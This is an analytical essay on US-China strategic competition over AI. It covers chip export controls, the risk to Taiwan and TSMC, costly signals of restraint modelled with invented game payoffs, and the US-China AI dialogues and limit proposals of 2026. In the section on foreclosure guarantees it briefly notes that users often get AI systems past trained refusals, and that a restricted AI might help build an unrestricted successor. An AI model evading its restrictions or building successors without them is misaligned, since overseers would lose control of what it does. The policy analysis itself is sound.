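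The first controls and ChatGPT arrived within eight weeks of each other, so timing cannot separate their effects on how much Beijing values AI. Governments that faced no such controls, including France and South Korea, also became much keener on AI after ChatGPT, so Beijing would probably have done so without the controls. The controls most likely raised the value Beijing places on making chips at home. China's rationing of the H200 supports this, since a government whose main new fear was falling behind in AI would have taken the chips.

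Even if the controls did make China want the lead more, they might still make it less likely to race. If the leader refuses to sell its technology, B, the payoff for coming second in the two-country race model, falls, and the valuation A − B rises. But a state short of chips also gains less from trying to speed up. In the earlier worked example, a state with a valuation of 10 has a g of 2 and accelerates if it puts the chance that its rival will do so above 50 percent. Suppose China starts there, and the controls raise its valuation to 14 but halve the effect of accelerating on its chance of winning, from 0.2 to 0.1:

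g = 0.1 × 14 = 1.4

With the shared loss c still at 4, China now accelerates only if it puts that chance above 65 percent. The controls would make China more willing to race than it was at the start only if they raised its valuation above 20, double the original.

This gives supporters of the controls some reassurance, but only if racing is the sole option. A state that wants the lead more and has less hope of winning it fairly has a stronger reason to steal models, sabotage its rival or look for another alternative to racing. The Cairo Review also claims that the American approach has blocked agreement on AI safety. That claim looks weaker since the Shenzhen summit, where the two leaders promised more cooperation on AI on the day the new rule took effect, although such promises are easy to make.

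### Taiwan

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the world's most advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's. The Cairo Review argues that this gives Beijing a new reason to act against the island. If Chinese leaders believed that American companies were nearing AGI with chips from Taiwan, they might take steps there that they would not otherwise consider.

Chip denial can affect this decision by convincing Beijing that the United States means to keep China down, which would make an American AGI look more dangerous. It also gives China less to lose from a war that destroys TSMC's factories. Such a war would hurt both countries if Chinese companies depended on TSMC as heavily as American ones do. If Washington has already cut China off from the best chips, the war would hurt the United States much more, and Beijing might see the damage as a gain.

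The argument that chip controls leave China with less to lose from a war over Taiwan is weaker than it sounds. To use invented numbers, suppose Beijing puts the total harm from a war at 100, counting casualties, sanctions, lost trade and the risk of nuclear escalation, and the loss of Taiwanese chips makes up 15 of that. Controls that already deny China the most advanced chips might cut the 15 to 10. The total would fall only to 95, which would change the decision only if Beijing were already close to attacking. China also still buys many less advanced chips from Taiwan. The H200 sales restore some of China's interest in keeping TSMC running, but Beijing has chosen to leave most of those chips in Hong Kong.

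China could not expect to gain the chipmaking capacity it lacked by invading Taiwan. Japan could hope to pump oil from the Dutch East Indies in 1941, but a chip factory needs constant supplies of foreign parts and chemicals, Dutch lithography machines, and engineers willing to work. An invasion would more likely destroy TSMC's output than transfer it to China. Beijing's claim to Taiwan is much older than AI and rests on nationalism and military geography, so looser chip controls would not remove it. Chips can also help China's armed forces prepare for a war, and defenders of the controls argue that denying China these chips makes an invasion harder.

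China could also attack Taiwan to stop American AI rather than to gain chips. Cutting off TSMC would stop new chips from arriving but would not affect the millions already in American data centres, and the United States already has several times China's computing power. An attack shortly before AGI would therefore come too late to prevent it. An attack years earlier could do far more damage to the American programme, but Chinese leaders would have to start a war based on a forecast. If they expect AI to develop gradually, as most of their public statements and chip purchases suggest, they have little reason to take that risk. A sudden American breakthrough, or an American claim of one, could change their minds faster than any chip rule.

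## How a state can show a rival what it wants

A rival has little reason to believe a government that says what it wants. Governments gain from sounding readier to fight than they are, because a rival that expects a hard response is less likely to attack. They also gain from sounding less ambitious than they are, because a rival that does not fear domination has less reason to race or strike. So a government that hoped to dominate through AI would make the same peaceful speeches as one that did not. Outsiders learn more from costly signals, which are actions that a state with other aims would lose too much by imitating.

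In *Demonstrating Restraint* (February 2026), Patell and Guest apply to AI four kinds of costly signal that the political scientist Quek had distinguished. The kinds differ in when the state pays and whether its later behaviour changes the bill:

| Signal | When the state pays | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A president vows publicly never to use AI to disarm a rival |
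| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | A government spends $100 billion on a crash programme to build AGI |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | A government promises to fund foreign inspectors at its data centres every year |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it can recover the cost later | A government keeps AI chips in a neutral country that will seize them if it attacks a rival |

Many actions combine several kinds of cost. Mobilising troops costs money at once and makes backing down embarrassing. Building a military base abroad is a sunk cost, and running it is an instalment cost. Quek's example of a reducible cost is a bomb shelter, which is expensive to build but saves lives if war comes, so building one suggests that a state is prepared to fight. The chips in the table are the opposite case, because their owner gets full value from them only by keeping the peace.

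### Proving that a lead would be harmless

Spending a fortune on AI is fairly good proof that a state wants it, but it is much harder for a state to prove that it would not abuse power it does not yet have. Patell and Guest study this problem with a game in which state A is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage over state B. A is either restrained, and would gain nothing by dominating B, or aggressive, and would gain a lot. Only A knows which it is. A sends a signal, and B decides whether to launch a preventive attack. If B does not attack, A gets its advantage and chooses whether to use it against B.

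Suppose a war would leave each side 10 worse off, while domination would be worth 50 to an aggressive A and would leave B 100 worse off (the numbers are invented). A restrained A would accept a sunk cost of up to 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive A would accept up to 60, because avoiding the war also gives it the chance to dominate. An aggressive state would accept any sunk cost that a restrained one would, so B learns nothing about A's aims from seeing A accept it. Instalment costs fail as a signal for the same reason.

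Tying hands can work because A incurs the penalty only if it dominates B. If the penalty is 50 or more, even an aggressive A gains nothing by dominating B instead of leaving it alone. B still cannot tell which kind of state it faces, but it no longer needs to know. Reducible costs have the same effect, except that A would lose assets instead of reputation.

In one special case, a pledge also reveals A's aims. An aggressive state might be so afraid of losing its advantage before using it, perhaps because B would catch up, that it would rather fight at once than accept a binding limit. Its refusal to pledge would then reveal its aggressive aims.

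Two difficulties make this harder in disputes over AI than in ordinary ones. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem, is that the penalty has to restrain A after AI has made it far stronger and richer. If domination turns out to be worth 500 to A, a penalty of 60 won't stop it. The second is that reputation is a particularly weak guarantee. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and other governments might have no way to punish a state that could dominate them.

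The type-shift problem is that a state's aims can change, either because new leaders take over or because power changes the current leaders. It is a version of the commitment problem behind preventive wars. In the example, B loses 10 by attacking and 100 if A dominates it. Even if B were certain that A's present leaders were restrained, it would do better to attack if it thought there was more than a 10 percent chance that A would later become aggressive. A large enough penalty would restrain aggressive successors too, but a signal that only reveals present aims would not.

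### Giving up the means to dominate

A state could also make itself unable to dominate its rival, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It might build AI systems that cannot design devastating weapons, or that refuse to help use such weapons against another country's sovereignty. It might also build weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks.

Each version has technical problems. Users often get AI systems to do things that developers trained them to refuse. A rival would need to check every powerful system it knew about and be confident that there were no secret ones. An AI with no military skills might still invent a material or machine that somebody else turned into a weapon, or help build a successor without the restrictions. A weapon that fires only in self-defence has to detect an attack, and its owner could try to fake one. Patell and Guest think narrower limits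 are more practical, such as a missile that disables itself over the rival's territory, because the missile only has to detect its own location.

Proposals also include steps that Washington could take soon. American developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, which set out how an AI system should behave. Congress could demand fuller reports on secret weapons programmes and a say before any first strike. The law would need careful wording, because one earlier bill applied only to operations lasting more than a week, and an AI-enabled strike might be over in hours. Such measures could also alarm a rival by suggesting that new AI weapons were on the way.

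None of these steps would fully reassure a government that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it. But real governments are much less certain, so partial reassurance may be enough. In the example, B attacks only if it thinks the chance of domination is above 10 percent. Suppose B thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, and a 50 percent chance that A would get one if so. The chance that A gets the advantage is then 20 percent, and B will hold back as long as it thinks A is less than 50 percent likely to abuse it. If B were certain that A would get the advantage, it would hold back only if it thought A was less than 10 percent likely to abuse it.

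How much reassurance a state must give therefore depends on what its rival believes about the technology and about war. If B expected to lose 50 from a war instead of 10, because both sides had nuclear weapons, it would hold back whenever the chance of domination was below 50 percent. A Chinese leadership that agreed with Fearon that AGI cannot defeat a nuclear deterrent would need very little reassurance about its survival. Promises also need to last only until the rival catches up. The main weakness of this argument is that a dramatic breakthrough could suddenly end the rival's doubts about AGI, and a government that had relied on those doubts would have to find stronger guarantees quickly.

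### Reassurance, resilience or speed

Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes a US strategy built around reassurance. Washington and Beijing would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, which is nearly the opposite of threatening sabotage. The United States would make the promise official doctrine and use its new AI capabilities in ways that did not suggest it planned to subjugate others. Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work. He would also have the United States gather better intelligence about Chinese AI, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind and, above all, build a society able to withstand AI-enabled attacks and accidents.

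Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen use "restraint" in a broader sense in *AI and Grand Strategy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. They want the United States to avoid military commitments abroad and rely more on diplomacy and trade. On this view, a rival's progress in AI matters only if the gap becomes large enough to threaten the American homeland, which they think nuclear deterrence keeps safe. A government that believed this would consider AI leadership less important to its security and would have less to hide from China.

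China might not notice the change, though. Lonergan and Jensen also want heavy investment in American data, computing power and energy, with lighter regulation, and to Beijing, that would look a lot like racing. They note that the Trump administration's military raids abroad and threats to seize land do not fit a strategy of restraint. A Chinese official deciding whether to trust an American promise about AI would probably give those actions more weight than the promise.

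Frelinger and Mueller try to make misjudgement less dangerous, which avoids the problem of persuading a rival. Their Rideout strategy relies on resilience rather than on winning the race or slowing it. It draws on the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, and it is meant to leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterwards.

The main objection to this strategy is its cost. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller notes that a state pays for most protection in advance, often by making its AI industry less efficient. An attacker can also look for whatever is left unprotected. American companies own most of what needs protecting and may resist spending money on a threat they do not take seriously. Some protective measures also make misjudgement more likely. Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing AI facilities, which would make them harder to attack but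 would also make it harder for China to see that nothing threatening was happening inside.

Kreps proposes that states develop AGI quickly and fairly openly. She compares the uncertain period before AGI to the years from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A shorter period would leave less time for such mistakes. States would publish enough for others to follow their progress, such as test results, the size of their training runs and the energy their data centres use, but would not have to publish their methods.

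Brundage sees speed itself as the danger, and points out that in 2025 the published safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if competitors did. Outside testers were getting days or weeks to examine a model, when two years earlier they sometimes had months. Brundage fears that governments under similar pressure will hand more decisions to machines, and that two automated systems could escalate a clash before any human understood it. AI might transform the balance between states in weeks, whereas the Cold War rivals had years to work out how to avoid disaster.

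This dispute depends largely on whether states would stay open while they raced. Kreps admits that one state could publish its work while another kept its own secret and gained an advantage, and she expects democracies to be more willing to publish than authoritarian governments. Her case also depends on her 2025 assumption that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, so speeding up could remove a decade or more of uncertainty. Progress since then has been closer to Brundage's forecast of 2027. If AGI is only a few years away, speeding up removes little uncertainty and still adds to the risk of accidents.

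Openness would also reveal more about a state's capabilities than about its aims. A rival can learn what a model can do from its published test scores, but a security-seeking state and an ambitious one could publish the same scores. Kreps hopes that AGI will help by simulating how each government would interpret the other's actions. Mueller doubts that even AGI could reliably predict decisions to go to war, because many factors affect them and there are few past cases to learn from.

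### When proof of resolve looks like ambition

A crash programme to build AGI shows that a state is willing to spend heavily to lead, so a rival may be less likely to expect it to give up. But it can also convince the rival that the state wants to dominate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a Chinese analyst initially sees a 50 percent chance that Washington cares little about reaching AGI first, a 30 percent chance that it wants to be first for security, and a 20 percent chance that it wants to dominate. The analyst thinks a government that cares little would launch a crash programme 5 percent of the time, one that wants security 50 percent of the time, and one that wants to dominate 90 percent of the time. If Washington launches one, the analyst should raise the chance that it wants to dominate from 20 percent to about 51 percent.

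| | Indifferent | Security-seeking | Ambitious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crash programme | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| After the crash programme | 7% | 42% | 51% |
| After the programme and an offer of inspections | 12% | 73% | 15% |

After the announcement, the analyst is 93 percent sure that Washington wants to be first. The analyst also sees a 51 percent chance that it wants to dominate, up from 20 percent. The announcement has therefore convinced the analyst of American determination, but it has also made a Chinese attack or crash programme more likely.

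The last row assumes that Washington also offers to let foreign inspectors into its data centres, which an indifferent or security-seeking government would do 60 percent of the time and an ambitious one only 10 percent. The analyst remains 88 percent sure that Washington wants to be first, but becomes much less worried about domination. The offer reassures the analyst only if inspections would obstruct a bid for dominance. If an ambitious government expected to evade them, it would offer them too, for the same reason that sunk costs failed in the game.

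Mueller sorts the ways of preventing an attack on an AI programme into three approaches, and each one sends a message that can interfere with the others:

| Approach | Example | What it tells the rival | How it can backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect and preempt | Hardening data centres, or destroying the rival's weapons before it uses them | An attack would fail | A state that nobody can hurt is harder to trust, and striking first may start the war |
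| Threaten and respond | Promising missile strikes in return for sabotage | An attack would cost too much | The forces needed to retaliate could also attack without provocation |
| Reassure and reward | Sharing technology, or leaving data centres exposed | Peace is better than attacking | The rival gains capabilities or learns where to strike |

A state cannot make its data centres as safe as possible and also leave them vulnerable as a guarantee of good behaviour. American AI is spread across many companies and sites, so Washington would struggle to make the whole industry vulnerable enough to reassure Beijing even if it wanted to. Threats can also fail to deter sabotage, because nobody would expect a nuclear response to a minor attack, and an attacker who hoped to remain anonymous might not fear any response.

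A few measures help with all three approaches. The ability to trace a covert attack makes threats more believable without frightening anyone who isn't planning to attack. Spare capacity and backup systems, unlike missiles, give a rival little to worry about. Mueller also recommends that a leading country avoid exaggerating what AGI could do for its armed forces, although he accepts that companies seeking investment are heard much more than the government on this subject.

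Mueller warns that reputations change slowly. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing writes that talk of a race makes cooperation look like surrender. Two or three friendly gestures by either government are therefore unlikely to do much to change the other's view of what it wants.

### Official talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held official talks on AI in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, direct official contact on AI safety then froze until President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A few days after the visit, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to new intergovernmental talks, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue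 on AI* (2026) reported.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the purpose as a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). A state would want to keep such models from terrorists whether or not it wanted to lead in AI, so the agreement is almost no evidence of how much either side values leadership. Bessent's comments on domestic policy are slightly better evidence. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* quotes him as saying that the government did not want to "stifle innovation" and that American companies' cooperation had all been voluntary. A Chinese official could reasonably infer that Washington was unwilling to give up much speed for safety.

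Xi and Trump apparently did not discuss chip controls in May. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes this partly to Beijing feeling less urgency to obtain relief as it pursues self-sufficiency. Beijing's later rationing of the H200 fits this explanation, but a government that badly wanted American chips might also keep quiet to protect its bargaining position.

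Bessent had expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but in July Quartz (2026) reported that the two sides had not settled who would attend, where they would meet or what they would discuss. It also reported that China wanted technical rather than political talks. China could prefer technical talks because engineers can solve shared problems without reopening every other dispute, or because it wants to avoid political commitments that would lock in the American lead.

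Contacts became more frequent before Xi's visit to the United States in September. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, met in New York, where their teams discussed a channel for raising concerns about AI, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). The Chinese account in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the wider economic talks as candid and constructive. Xi then told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to Stan's *'Always under human control'* (2026).

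On 26 September, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported a White House announcement that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry had said only that it respected the American wording. If the two governments describe their agreement on a name differently, they could easily misunderstand each other about a threat.

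Xiao Qian recommends talks on terminology, exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises and a way to communicate about AI incidents. The communication channel could be most useful after a malfunction that looked like an attack, when a government would have little time to decide what had happened. But a state that had attacked deliberately would also call it an accident, so the channel would need to carry technical evidence as well as assurances.

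### The proposals of November 2026

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). The limits would rise over time, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

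If governments adopted such limits, their responses could reveal a lot about what they want. A shared limit makes a tie more likely, which a security-seeking state would welcome and an ambitious one would try to avoid. Acceptance would be stronger evidence of security-seeking from the United States than from China, because the country in front gives up more by stopping. China could accept just because a limit on the leader would help it catch up. Until governments adopt the limits, the proposal mainly shows what OpenAI's leaders are prepared to say, and Beijing would be wrong to treat it as American policy.

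The choice of measure matters too. OpenAI's leaders suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. If he is right, an ambitious state could sign the agreement, keep its perplexity score within the limit and improve its models in other ways, so its signature would be no evidence of its aims.

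On the same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to his office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

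Nearly any government could sign the principle of human control, including one that hoped to dominate the world with an AI it fully controlled. Xi has already endorsed it, so Washington would learn little from a Chinese signature, although a refusal would be alarming. Agreeing to disclosure and independent checks would be more revealing, because a state with a secret programme would have the most to lose from them. But a state might also refuse them to protect ordinary commercial or military secrets, so other governments would learn more if the checks were narrow enough for a state with no such programme to accept.
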